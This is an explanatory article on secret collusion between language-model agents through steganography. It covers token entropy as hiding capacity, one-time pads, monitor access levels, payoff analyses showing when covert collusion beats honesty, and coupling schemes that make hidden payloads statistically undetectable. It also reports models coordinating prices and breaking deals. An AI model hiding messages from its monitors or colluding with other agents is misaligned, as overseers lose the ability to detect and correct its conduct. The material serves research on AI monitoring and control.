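# Covert steganographic collusion between language models, and the limits of black-box optimisation in preventing it

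## Hidden messages and language models: the background

Secret collusion is coordination between AI agents that breaks their designer's rules and is hidden from their overseers in innocent-looking messages. It depends on steganography, which hides the existence of a message by placing it inside another, whereas encryption hides only the content. Steganography is far older than computers. Herodotus tells of a warning of Persian invasion that reached the Greeks hidden under the wax of a writing tablet. Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* recounts how the ten Russian spies whom the FBI arrested in 2010 had hidden messages in the pixels of ordinary pictures on public websites.

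Researchers usually illustrate hidden communication with the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories presented in 1983 and published in 1984. Two accomplices, by convention Alice and Bob, are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter before passing it on. He allows the letters partly because he hopes to deceive one of the prisoners with a forged or altered one. Encryption alone would not help, because ciphertext does not look like language, and the warden would put them both in solitary confinement if he saw it. They need to hide the plan in letters that read like ordinary ones. Simmons called such a hidden channel "subliminal".

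According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), Simmons told the story partly to disguise a problem that was then classified, so that academics would think about it. The United States and the Soviet Union planned to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to consider what else the other's equipment might secretly transmit along with the permitted data. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the simplest way to cheat. The host country holds a key that decrypts every transmission, so it can check that the message is exactly the agreed one. But if two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same message, the sender's choice between them carries one bit to a receiver who can tell them apart. The host finds nothing wrong, because either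 ciphertext decrypts to the agreed message.

The same thing can happen wherever a sender has several equally acceptable ways to say something, and language models nearly always do.

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, applied the prisoners' problem to AI agents, which are language models that act on someone's behalf and send messages as they work. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) describes a procurement platform on which agents of competing suppliers submit bids. Two of these agents correspond to Alice and Bob, and the monitor, which may be the platform's staff, a program they run, or both, corresponds to the warden. The agents' outputs, U, correspond to the letters, and the payload, M, perhaps a price below which neither agent will bid, corresponds to the escape plan. Alice and Bob knew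 each other before their arrest and could have agreed on a secret then. The agents' equivalent of that secret is their shared knowledge, K, which is whatever both hold that lets one encode and the other decode, such as a key, a convention or a private text.

### Why a model's text has room for a message

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the text reaches a length limit or the software draws a special token that marks the end.

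Suppose an agent has to confirm a delivery for Monday. The first token of its reply might be "We" with probability 0.4, "The" with 0.3, "Your" with 0.2, and something else the rest of the time (these numbers are made up). The reply has to say Monday, but whether it begins with "We" or "The" makes no difference to the customer, and a random draw decides it. A reply of a hundred tokens contains many such draws.

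Some of this freedom concerns only wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model that answers a question about France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris", which all mean the same thing. Other choices affect the content. Farquhar and colleagues also looked at how a model would rewrite sentences of a short biography, and found that one attempt might turn to the person's family and the next to their profession. The model could also vary the order of the facts, and an editor who replaced words with synonyms would not change that order.

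Google already uses this freedom for a benign purpose. SynthID-Text, built by Dathathri and colleagues, watermarks the output of Google's Gemini models so that a detector can later recognise it. At each step, the system draws several candidate tokens from the model's distribution and runs a tournament between them, scored by functions that depend on a secret key. Over a long enough text, the winning tokens score higher than expected by chance, and a detector with the key can measure the excess. The watermark conveys only that the system wrote the text, which is much less information than a secret plan would contain. But in a live trial on nearly 20 million responses, user feedback showed no loss of quality, which suggests that a key can steer a model's word choices at very large scale without readers minding.

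### Measuring the room: entropy and mutual information

Claude Shannon's information theory, which dates from 1948, gives the units. The entropy of a random variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has none. Entropy is calculated the same way for a language model's next token. It is near zero when the model is almost sure what comes next, so that sampling almost always picks the same token, and over 3 bits when a dozen tokens are about equally likely.

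*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses this to estimate how much a message can hide. The capacity grows in proportion to the number of tokens times the entropy per token, which the survey puts at several bits for typical agent traffic. At 3 bits per token, a 200-token message would have room for at most 600 bits, or 75 characters of plain text. Many current systems probably have less room, since Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next token and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. Entropy also depends on the prompt and on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. But a price floor or the name of the firm chosen to win an auction fits into a few dozen bits, and agents that exchange messages often can spread a payload over many of them.

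Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose Alice tosses a fair coin and Bob sees it through a dirty window, misreading it one time in ten. He began with 1 bit of uncertainty and still has 0.47, so his view of the coin gave him about 0.53 bits. If the window were so dirty that he was wrong half the time, he would learn nothing and the mutual information would be zero. Motwani and colleagues count a hidden channel as working only if the mutual information between the payload and the receiver's estimate of it is above zero.

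Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), measures how much Y reveals about X to someone who already knows a third variable, Z. In one example, M and K are fair coins tossed separately, and U is an announcement of whether they match. A listener who has seen neither coin learns nothing about M from U, because a match is equally likely whether M shows heads or tails, so I(M;U) = 0. A listener who has seen K can work out M from U, so I(M;U|K) = 1 bit. The monitor is in the first listener's position and the receiving agent is in the second's. Much of the dispute over whether training can close the channel is about the difference between I(M;U) and I(M;U|K).

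### Keys

The two coins are a very short one-time pad. A one-time pad is a random key, as long as the message, that the sender and receiver share and use only once. The sender combines the message and key bit by bit using XOR, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. For example, the message 1011 and the key 0110 give 1101. The receiver XORs 1101 with the same key to recover 1011.

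Someone who intercepts 1101 without the key learns nothing about which four-bit message was sent. For each of the sixteen possible messages, exactly one key would have produced 1101, and all sixteen keys were equally likely. Anderson and Petitcolas point to Shannon's proof that this holds however much computing power the opponent has. Each pad must be used only once, though. If the sender uses the same pad for two messages, anyone who XORs the two ciphertexts cancels the key and gets the XOR of the two messages, which is often enough to recover both. The number of possible pads doubles with every bit, so a 100-bit message has more than 10³⁰ of them, too many for a monitor to try.

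A pad hides the content of a message, but Alice needs to hide that the message exists. To anyone without the key, the pad's output looks like a run of fair coin tosses. A language model already uses random numbers to sample its text. If the sender replaces those numbers with the encrypted bits in the right way, the text may look just as it would have without them.

Alice and Bob need to have met to share a pad, but public-key cryptography removes that requirement. Bob makes two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the private key decrypts. This protection is weaker in principle than a pad's because it relies on a computation that nobody knows how to do in reasonable time, while a pad is secure whatever the opponent can compute. With public-key encryption, a monitor can know everything the sender knows, including the public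 key, and still be unable to read what the sender wrote.

Cryptographers usually assume that the opponent knows the method and lacks only the key. Anderson and Petitcolas trace this principle to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 and also apply it to the warden. The assumption is sensible for AI agents, because a monitor can read the same papers on steganography that were in the agents' training data, though it may lack the key K.

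### What the monitor can see and change

A passive monitor only reads messages, while an active one can also alter them. People have long monitored messages actively. In 1586 the English secret police, who had broken the cipher of Mary Queen of Scots, forged a postscript to one of her letters asking for the names of the men who were to kill Queen Elizabeth, and got them. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a twentieth-century censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", in case the wording was a signal. The reply, "is father dead or deceased?", showed that the change had disrupted what was probably a hidden channel.

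For AI agents, the second question is how much of the model the monitor can access. A black-box monitor sees only inputs and outputs, and sometimes only part of those. On the procurement platform, each agent belongs to a different firm, so the operator sees messages, tool calls and their timing, but none of the private prompts. A white-box monitor also sees the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while it runs). Motwani and colleagues consider both kinds of monitor. Their weakest can only eavesdrop on the agents' channels. A stronger passive monitor can also inspect each agent's state and rerun its computation. Active monitors can insert messages into the channels, and the most powerful can modify the agents.

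Even with black-box access, Farquhar and colleagues could estimate how uncertain GPT-4 was about the meaning of an answer. They asked the same question repeatedly and grouped the replies, without using the model's token probabilities, which OpenAI did not release at the time. They could repeat a question as often as they liked, but an operator who watches a competitor's agent in live bidding usually gets each message once.

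Optimisation is called black-box here when the score that guides training depends only on the model's outputs. The trainer may well own the model and be free to change every weight. For example, a company that penalises its agents whenever their messages look suspicious is doing black-box optimisation, even though it can inspect the model's internals.

### The paper by Motwani and colleagues

Motwani and six colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Oxford, Google DeepMind and Armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, posted their paper in February 2024. A peer-reviewed version, *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, appeared that December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. A revision followed in July 2025, according to the reference list of *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*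 (2026). Three claims in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* matter most here. The first is that models are gaining the skills that secret collusion needs. The group tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and none could manage the advanced methods, but GPT-4 was well ahead of the rest. The second is that shared knowledge makes the hidden channel possible. Ideally this is common knowledge, which each agent has, knows the other has, knows the other knows it has, and so on without end. The third is a theorem that black-box optimisation cannot in general be relied on to stop the hidden messages if the shared knowledge is large enough or the trainer does not know what it is.

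## What secret collusion is and when agents gain from it

Motwani and colleagues define secret collusion for a setting in which several agents, each with its own objective, exchange messages through channels that work like shared logs. Every group of agents has its own log. Three agents, for example, have seven logs: one for all three, one for each pair and one for each agent alone. Whatever an agent writes in a log reaches the whole group at once, and every member knows that the others have received it. Two agents can therefore exchange messages that a third can't read, but a monitor can read every log.

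The monitor has one of four levels of access, from only reading the logs to changing the agents. The agents may encrypt their messages as long as the monitor can decrypt them.

Collusion here means any coordination that deviates from the rules the system's designer intended. Steganography makes it secret by hiding the agents' messages, though either can occur without the other.

On the procurement platform, it is not obvious whose rules count. A supplier may welcome its agent arranging higher prices with a competitor's agent, even though the platform's operator forbids it. The definition fits if the operator is the designer, since the operator set up the market where the agents meet. Even then, the operator may not have specified which kinds of coordination are forbidden. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes this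 as the boundary problem, in which coordination can be harmful or useful depending on the context, and current detection algorithms struggle to distinguish the two.

### Neighbouring cases and hard cases

Agents collude openly when they break the rules without hiding it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a simulation in which models running rival vending machines coordinated prices by email, and the model that had proposed a minimum price soon undercut it. A monitor can catch this by reading the emails. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns developers not to train agents against what such monitoring finds, because that would encourage less visible forms of collusion.

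A monitor that cannot decrypt a message can still see that it is encrypted, and can block it or demand the key. A watermark is closer to steganography, because its signal is hidden in ordinary-looking text. Watermarking can use the same technique as secret collusion, but the company that runs the model authorises and inserts the signal and holds the key, so no agent is coordinating with another against the designer's rules.

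Shorthand is harder to classify. Agents that developers train together may settle on "ungrounded conventions", meanings that do not follow from the ordinary sense of the words. Motwani and colleagues write that these may be seen as a form of steganography. For example, two warehouse agents might come to use "Noted, thanks" to mean that a shelf has space and "Thanks, noted" to mean that it is full, while the monitor takes both for politeness. This is a hidden channel but not yet secret collusion, because the agents were free to report shelf space in plain words and have broken no rule. It would become secret collusion if they began using the same phrases to tell a competitor's agent whether to bid. If the shorthand were a string of odd symbols, it would not look innocuous, and the monitor would at least know to ask about it.

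A convention's effect on efficiency may help the monitor tell which kind it has found. Shorthand usually makes messages shorter, while steganography generally makes a channel carry less. The agents in this setting also already have private logs that only the monitor can read, so Motwani and colleagues conclude that the monitor generally has reason to believe that any use of steganography is meant to evade it. Efficiency is weaker evidence when the convention is a habit left over from training, which may persist even though it no longer saves anything.

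Another hard case is a model that signals to a human user. In one test, Motwani and colleagues had GPT-4 pass inside information to a user in code. They call this secret collusion too, although their definition strictly covers only AI agents that collude with each other. In both cases, a sender and a receiver share a codebook that the monitor lacks. But a human user can propose the code and may have their own reasons for wanting the information, so only the model's behaviour needs to be explained by its training or prompting.

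### High prices without any messages

Sellers can also keep prices high without sending each other anything. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market, in most experiments two at a time. The algorithms used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how profitable each price has proved in each situation and updates it by trial and error. They chose among 15 prices, remembered only the previous round, and had no instruction to collude. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the researchers measured how far profits had risen:

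Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per firm, and π_M is the profit each would earn if a single monopolist set both prices. π_N is the profit per firm in the competitive equilibrium, where neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its price alone. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. The algorithms reached a Δ between 0.7 and 0.9.

Economists count high prices as collusion only when a scheme of reward and punishment makes undercutting unprofitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) relays the distinction between "genuine" collusion, which such a scheme sustains, and "spurious" collusion, in which the algorithms have failed to find a profitable price cut. Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment by forcing one algorithm to undercut the other for one round. The other cut its own price in response, both prices then gradually recovered, and in more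 than 95% of cases the undercutting was unprofitable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and saw the same pattern. But the rival usually cut its price even when they forced an algorithm to *raise* its own, which is hard to explain as punishment. They also calculated that the best possible deviation against each trained partner would increase profits by 17.5% on average. On their account, prices stay high because the algorithms never try this more profitable deviation. Calvano and colleagues, however, had found that in about half of their sessions each algorithm was already playing its best response to the other. The high prices are therefore well established, but whether deterrence sustains them is disputed. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithms from separate training runs, coordination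 fell by 80%, so what the algorithms had learned worked mainly with their original partners.

Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told models in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. The models could communicate only through the prices they set. Pairs of models quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level, and an updated version of the study found the same with GPT-5.2. To investigate why, the researchers replaced a model's written reasoning at one point with a passage about avoiding price wars, and its prices rose.

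The result depends heavily on the conditions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient models priced 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 10% when one model was short-sighted, 7% when one had less data about its competitor, and 3% with five sellers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that models could keep prices high when they saw the raw price history and set a price every round. Models that worked from summaries of their own profits and only periodically updated their pricing moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

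There is also evidence from a real market. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, margins at German petrol stations with one or two local competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, which were not language models. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the algorithms.

Price collusion of this kind may break the designer's rules, but it is not secret collusion, because the agents send no hidden message. Even a monitor that could read every message perfectly would not prevent it. It becomes secret collusion if the prices carry a code. For example, two suppliers' agents could use the last digits of their bids to signal which of them should win the next contract. Only those two agents would understand the signal, even though everyone could see the bids. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent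 Systems* lists both the amount and the timing of bids as possible carriers of hidden messages.

Agents that can already keep prices high by watching each other gain little from a hidden channel. The channel probably helps most when agents do not coordinate through prices alone, as with Keppo and colleagues' five sellers, or when they need to share information that prices do not reveal, such as whose turn it is to win.

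### Why hiding can pay

Motwani and colleagues split an agent's objective, J, into two terms. The goal term, g, measures success at the task, such as the value of an investment portfolio. The conduct term, h, covers conditions on how the agent achieves it, such as not committing fraud. They simply add the two:

J = g + h

They then compare three joint strategies: regular behaviour (f), open collusion (f_c) and secret collusion (f_sc). They assume that collusion helps with the task equally whether it is open or secret, and that the agents lose conduct score only if the monitor catches them, which it does only when they collude openly:

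g(f_sc) = g(f_c) > g(f)

h(f_sc) = h(f) > h(f_c)

From this they conclude that J(f_sc) > J(f) > J(f_c), so agents gain most from secret collusion, less from honesty and least from open collusion. Suppose each agent receives a reward of 10 for honest work and 14 if the two collude, with a penalty of 6 for getting caught.

| Strategy | Goal term g | Conduct term h | Total J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | 0 | 10 |
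| Open collusion | 14 | −6 | 8 |
| Secret collusion, never caught | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Under the two assumptions, agents always do better by colluding secretly than by working honestly or colluding openly. Secret collusion does as well as honest work on conduct and better on the task. Compared with open collusion, it does equally well on the task and better on conduct.

The order of the other two strategies does not follow from the assumptions. If getting caught cost 3 instead of 6, both assumptions would still hold, but open collusion would score 11 and beat honest work. The full ranking needs a further condition, that the penalty exceeds the gain:

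h(f) − h(f_c) > g(f_c) − g(f)

In the table this is 6 > 4. Idowu and colleagues likewise describe sanctions against human cartels as meant to push the expected payoff from collusion below the payoff from compliance. The missing condition does not affect the main conclusion, but it determines what agents do if they cannot hide. They do best to work honestly if the penalty is 6, and to collude where the monitor can see them if it is 3.

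### When the monitor sometimes catches them

No monitor catches every hidden message, and few would miss them all. Let p be the probability that the monitor catches the secret colluders, and suppose they keep their gain but pay the penalty. Their expected score is then

J(f_sc) = 14 − 6p

This is more than the 10 for honest work when 6p < 4, or p < 2/3. In general, if G is the gain from collusion and L is the penalty, the agents gain from hiding when p < G/L. With the smaller penalty of 3, they do better by hiding than by working honestly even if the monitor catches them every time, so better detection would not deter them without a larger penalty.

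The threshold falls if the operator also cancels the corrupt contract. Agents it catches then fall back to 10 and lose 6, so the expected score from hiding is 14 − 10p, and agents gain from hiding only when p is below 0.4. Hiding may also lower the agents' score directly, since steganography takes up room that they could have used for the task. A loss of 1 would reduce the original threshold from two thirds to one half.

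False alarms make secret collusion more attractive. If the monitor wrongly punishes honest agents with probability q, honest work is worth 10 − 6q, and secret collusion is the better choice whenever p − q < 2/3. With q at 0.1, the monitor would have to catch about 77% of secret colluders to deter them. Deterrence therefore depends on how well the monitor tells guilty agents from innocent ones, and raising both punishment rates equally adds none. If hidden messages were statistically identical to ordinary ones, a monitor judging by the text alone would flag both equally often. Then p would equal q, and no penalty, however large, would make honesty the better choice.

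The more hidden messages agents send, the more likely the monitor is to catch one. If each message carries an independent 5% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one exceeds two thirds after 22 messages. An agent that needs only one message to name the next winner is therefore much harder to deter than one that has to negotiate.

### What the argument leaves open

These comparisons assume that the agents adopt a strategy together, so they show that both do better by colluding secretly than by both being honest, but not that each will keep to the agreement. An agent might do better still by agreeing to a high price and then undercutting it, as happened with the vending machines. Idowu and colleagues note that collusion is stable only if the members can detect cheating and credibly punish it. Competition authorities exploit this weakness by offering immunity to the first cartel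 member to confess. MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion that way in the European truck cartel. Cheating is less of a problem for agents that share a single score, because neither gains by betraying the other.

The main conclusion does not depend on adding g and h. Motwani and colleagues acknowledge that the two are rarely separate, since a developer may train a model on a single human rating that covers both the result and the conduct. Secret collusion still scores higher than honesty or open collusion under any rating that rises when either the result or the apparent conduct improves while the other stays the same. This is because it gets better results than honesty with equal apparent conduct, and appears better behaved than open collusion with equal results. Only the numerical thresholds depend on the addition.

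The objection is stronger when the outcome itself reveals the collusion. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chica and colleagues penalised Q-learning agents for pricing above market averages. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. A penalty on prices applies however the agents coordinated them, so h(f_sc) falls along with h(f_c), and secret collusion in the table would score 8 instead of 14. The same would be true if an agent's objective penalised collusion whether or not anyone noticed it. The assumption that h(f_sc) equals h(f) therefore fits agents whose score depends on what the monitor detects. Training on human ratings tends to produce such a score, because raters can mark down only what they notice.

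Motwani and colleagues also argue that secret collusion requires no intent to deceive. They call it a form of deception in the sense that it systematically causes false beliefs. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so if open coordination loses points and coded coordination does not, training can favour the code without either agent representing the monitor as something to fool. Leaving out intent makes the definition easier to apply, since Idowu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to prove whether an agent intended to coordinate or reached a profitable collusive state by accident. An investigator could instead check whether the agents return to plain words once the monitor stops penalising the topic. If they do, they were probably hiding it, and if they keep using the code, it may be shorthand.

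Training may not find secret collusion even when it scores highest. After two million training steps, the algorithms that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined still missed a deviation worth 17.5% of their profit, which one agent could have made alone. A hidden code is harder to discover by trial and error because two agents have to learn it. A sender gains nothing from encoding until the receiver can decode, and the receiver has no reason to look for a code that nobody is using yet.

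## When a hidden message cannot be detected

A penalty deters secret collusion only if the monitor flags messages with a payload more often than innocent ones. The more the payload changes what the agents would normally send, the larger this difference in flagging rates can be. The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a measure of that change in 1998.

Let C(u) be the probability that an agent with nothing to hide sends the message u, so that C is the cover distribution. Let S(u) be the probability that the agent sends u when it is also hiding a payload. Cachin compared the two by their relative entropy, or KL divergence, in bits:

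D(C‖S) = Σ C(u) log₂ [C(u) / S(u)]

D(C‖S) is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If it is at most ε, the method is ε-secure against a monitor that reads messages without altering them, and if it is zero, the method is perfectly secure.

Suppose an agent's innocent replies begin with "We" half the time and "The" the other half, and that hiding a payload shifts this to 60% and 40%. The relative entropy is then

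0.5 log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.029 bits

Any test that a monitor runs, however sophisticated, comes down to flagging some possible messages and passing the rest. If two distributions are close, they give every set of messages similar probabilities. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, turns this into a limit on the monitor. If p is the share of payload-carrying messages that it flags and q the share of innocent ones, then

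p − q ≤ √(ε ln 2 / 2)

In the example, the limit is about 0.101. A monitor that flags every reply beginning with "We" catches 60% of the replies that carry hidden messages and wrongly flags 50% of the innocent ones. The gap is 0.1, so no other test could do noticeably better. A monitor that must never flag an innocent reply misses at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of the hidden messages, which is 98% here.

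Small differences add up over many messages, because the relative entropies of independent messages sum. The colluding suppliers' agents described earlier gained from hiding messages as long as p − q stayed below two thirds. By Pinsker's inequality, a monitor needs a total relative entropy of at least 1.28 bits to reach that gap. With this bias, that requires at least 44 replies, and a direct calculation gives about 90. Under perfect security, the total stays at zero however many messages the agents exchange. Every test then flags messages with hidden content as often as those without, so no statistical test can reliably detect the hidden message, as *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (Wang and Moulin, 2008) states.

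### Three families of methods

Motwani and colleagues divide steganography into three families, which differ in the kind of monitor they can withstand.

The oldest methods change an existing text or picture. In the 1980s, according to Quanta Magazine, Margaret Thatcher allegedly had her ministers' word processors reprogrammed so that each used slightly different spacing between words, to identify the source of leaks. Such methods rely on the monitor not seeing the change or on weaknesses in its software. They do badly by Cachin's measure. If the innocent version is one fixed text, it has probability 1 and every altered version has probability 0, so a monitor that knows the original can detect any change.

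Methods with computational security hide a payload from any monitor whose computing power is limited. Methods with information-theoretic security hide it from every monitor, even one with unlimited computing power. Both make more demands on the agents:

| | Changing an existing text | Computational security | Information-theoretic security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withstands | Monitors that overlook small changes | Monitors with bounded computing power | All monitors that only read |
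| Keys | None | Public keys, or a shared generator of pseudorandom numbers | A shared one-time pad |
| What the sender must know about its own innocent messages | Nothing | How to draw samples of them | Their exact probabilities |

In all three, the agents must also agree on how to encode and decode.

### Security against a monitor with limited computing power

In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn recast the prisoners' problem as a game. The warden may first draw as many innocent messages as he likes. He then chooses payloads, receives either messages that carry them or innocent messages of the same length, and has to guess which. His advantage is again p − q, the difference between how often he answers "hidden" in the two cases. A method is secure if every warden with a realistic running time has a negligible advantage, meaning that the advantage shrinks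 faster than 1 over any fixed power of the key length.

The proof uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The sender uses it to select among ordinary draws from the channel. If the function were truly random, the selected messages would follow the channel's own distribution exactly. A warden who could distinguish the sender's messages from ordinary ones could therefore distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one, which would break a basic tool of cryptography.

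The result requires only that the sender can draw samples from the channel, without knowing any probabilities, and that the channel has enough entropy that every possible next block of text has a probability below one half. The method is slow, hiding about one bit per block before error correction.

Hopper and colleagues also proved that secure steganography in this sense exists if and only if one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most modern cryptography depends on them. A monitor therefore can't expect to find an efficient detector that works against every steganographic method, because such a detector would mean that one-way functions don't exist.

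*Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) drops the assumption that the prisoners, Alice and Bob, share a key that the warden lacks. Information-theoretic security is then impossible, because Bob's only advantage over the warden is his private key, and a warden with unlimited computing power could try every private key that fits the public one. Against a warden with limited computing power, however, von Ahn and Hopper proved that hidden messages can be secure under standard assumptions, such as the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption. The encrypted payload must look like uniformly random bits, which ordinary encryption does not guarantee. Even a warden who knows Bob's public key and chooses the payload himself then cannot tell whether Alice's message contains it.

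Only one of the two parties has to act conspicuously. In von Ahn and Hopper's example, a government employee leaks a story to a reporter who openly publishes a public key every day. The employee, who needs to avoid suspicion, does not have to publish anything.

### Coupling a payload to ordinary messages

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) showed that a method meets Cachin's strictest condition, a relative entropy of exactly zero, if and only if it comes from a coupling of the encrypted payload and the message. A coupling is a joint distribution of two variables that leaves the distribution of each one unchanged.

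Suppose that an agent has three possible replies, a, b and c, which it normally sends with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and that it wants to hide one bit, M. It first combines M with a key bit K by XOR. The result, X, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever M is. This table gives one coupling of X with the replies:

| | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
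| X = 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

If X is 0, the agent sends a. If X is 1, it tosses a fair coin to choose between b and c. X is 0 half the time, so a still appears with probability 1/2. Replies b and c each appear with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The bottom row is therefore the same as the cover distribution, and D(C‖S) = 0. The receiver reads a as 0 and b or c as 1, then applies the key to recover M without error.

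A monitor that knows this table can work out X as easily as the receiver can. But as in the earlier two-coin example, a monitor without K cannot learn anything about M from X, or even tell whether there is a payload. If U is the reply, then I(M;U) = 0 while I(M;U|K) = 1 bit.

Other couplings of the same variables are just as secure but less useful. The agent could ignore X and send its usual reply, which leaves the frequencies unchanged but reveals nothing about X. It could also choose with equal probability between a and b when X is 0, and between a and c when X is 1. The frequencies would again be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, but the receiver could infer X only from b or c, which together arrive half the time, and so would get half a bit on average.

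The joint entropy H(X,U) ranks the three options:

| Coupling | H(X,U) | Bits conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Reply ignores X | 2.5 | 0 |
| Reply a is ambiguous | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reply always reveals X | 1.5 | 1 |

The pattern follows from the identity I(X;U) = H(X) + H(U) − H(X,U). The entropy of the encrypted payload is fixed, and perfect security fixes the entropy of the message, so the sender conveys the most information by minimising the joint entropy. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a perfectly secure method has the highest possible throughput if and only if it uses such a minimum-entropy coupling. The information conveyed still cannot exceed the entropy of the messages. In the example, the three replies have an entropy of 1.5 bits, and the unused half bit is the coin toss between b and c.

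An exact minimum-entropy coupling is hard to find for realistic distributions. The problem is strongly NP-hard (*Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings*, 2025), so no known efficient method always solves it. But efficient approximations come within one bit of the minimum joint entropy and still reproduce both original distributions exactly. Agents that use an approximation therefore lose some throughput but are no easier to detect.

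A language model has far too many possible replies to list in a table, so Schroeder de Witt and colleagues coupled the payload to one token at a time. They tested this by hiding 80 random bits at a time in the output of GPT-2, a speech model and an image model. The measured relative entropy was no larger than the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. Three earlier methods, which are close to perfectly secure, had far higher relative entropy on these channels. At its most thorough setting, the new method also hid more bits per token than any of the three. These results suggest that when the sender knows the cover distribution exactly, the trade-off described in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* is weak. That paper holds that agents can become harder to detect only by sending less hidden information.

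Speed is a bigger problem. At the most thorough setting, the coupling took about ten times as long as running the model. The GPT-2 tests also used a restricted vocabulary, in one version only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) argues that the method is too slow for a model's full vocabulary and sometimes gets bits wrong, though the error rate in the original tests was below one bit in a million.

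The entropy ceiling can also be used to check claims about capacity. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues estimated that 30 seconds of synthetic voicemail could hide 225 kilobytes, a figure repeated by Quanta Magazine. But they put the speech model's entropy at 0.35 bits per step. At 24,000 steps a second, that allows at most 252,000 bits in 30 seconds, or about 32 kilobytes. The estimate was probably meant to be 225 kilo*bits*.

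### What perfect security assumes

The guarantee depends on four assumptions: the sender knows the exact cover distribution, the receiver can reproduce the sender's probabilities, the two share a secret key, and the message arrives unaltered. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) describes the prior coordination agents need as a strong requirement. An inexact cover distribution or a badly used key gives the monitor evidence. Mismatched probabilities or an altered message can prevent the payload from reaching the receiver, but without giving the monitor evidence.

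**The exact cover distribution.** This assumption is unrealistic for human writing. Cachin told Quanta Magazine that perfectly simulating a person's text is not feasible, and Jessica Fridrich of Binghamton University, who studies hidden data in digital media, said the same of photographs. A language model agent's innocent messages, however, are already random draws from probabilities that its software calculates. To hide a payload perfectly, the agent therefore only has to match its own usual output rather than a person's writing.

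Hiding a message this way works only where machine-written messages are normal. "Everything depends on what will be typical," Fridrich said. Machine-written messages are typical on a platform designed for agents to write all the bids.

The match also has to cover everything the monitor sees. If the agent normally samples from its whole vocabulary, hiding a payload using only the 40 most likely tokens changes the distribution, however exact the coupling. Timing and tool use matter too, as *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* points out. An agent that takes ten times as long to reply when it hides a message could be easy to spot, even if its text matches its normal distribution exactly.

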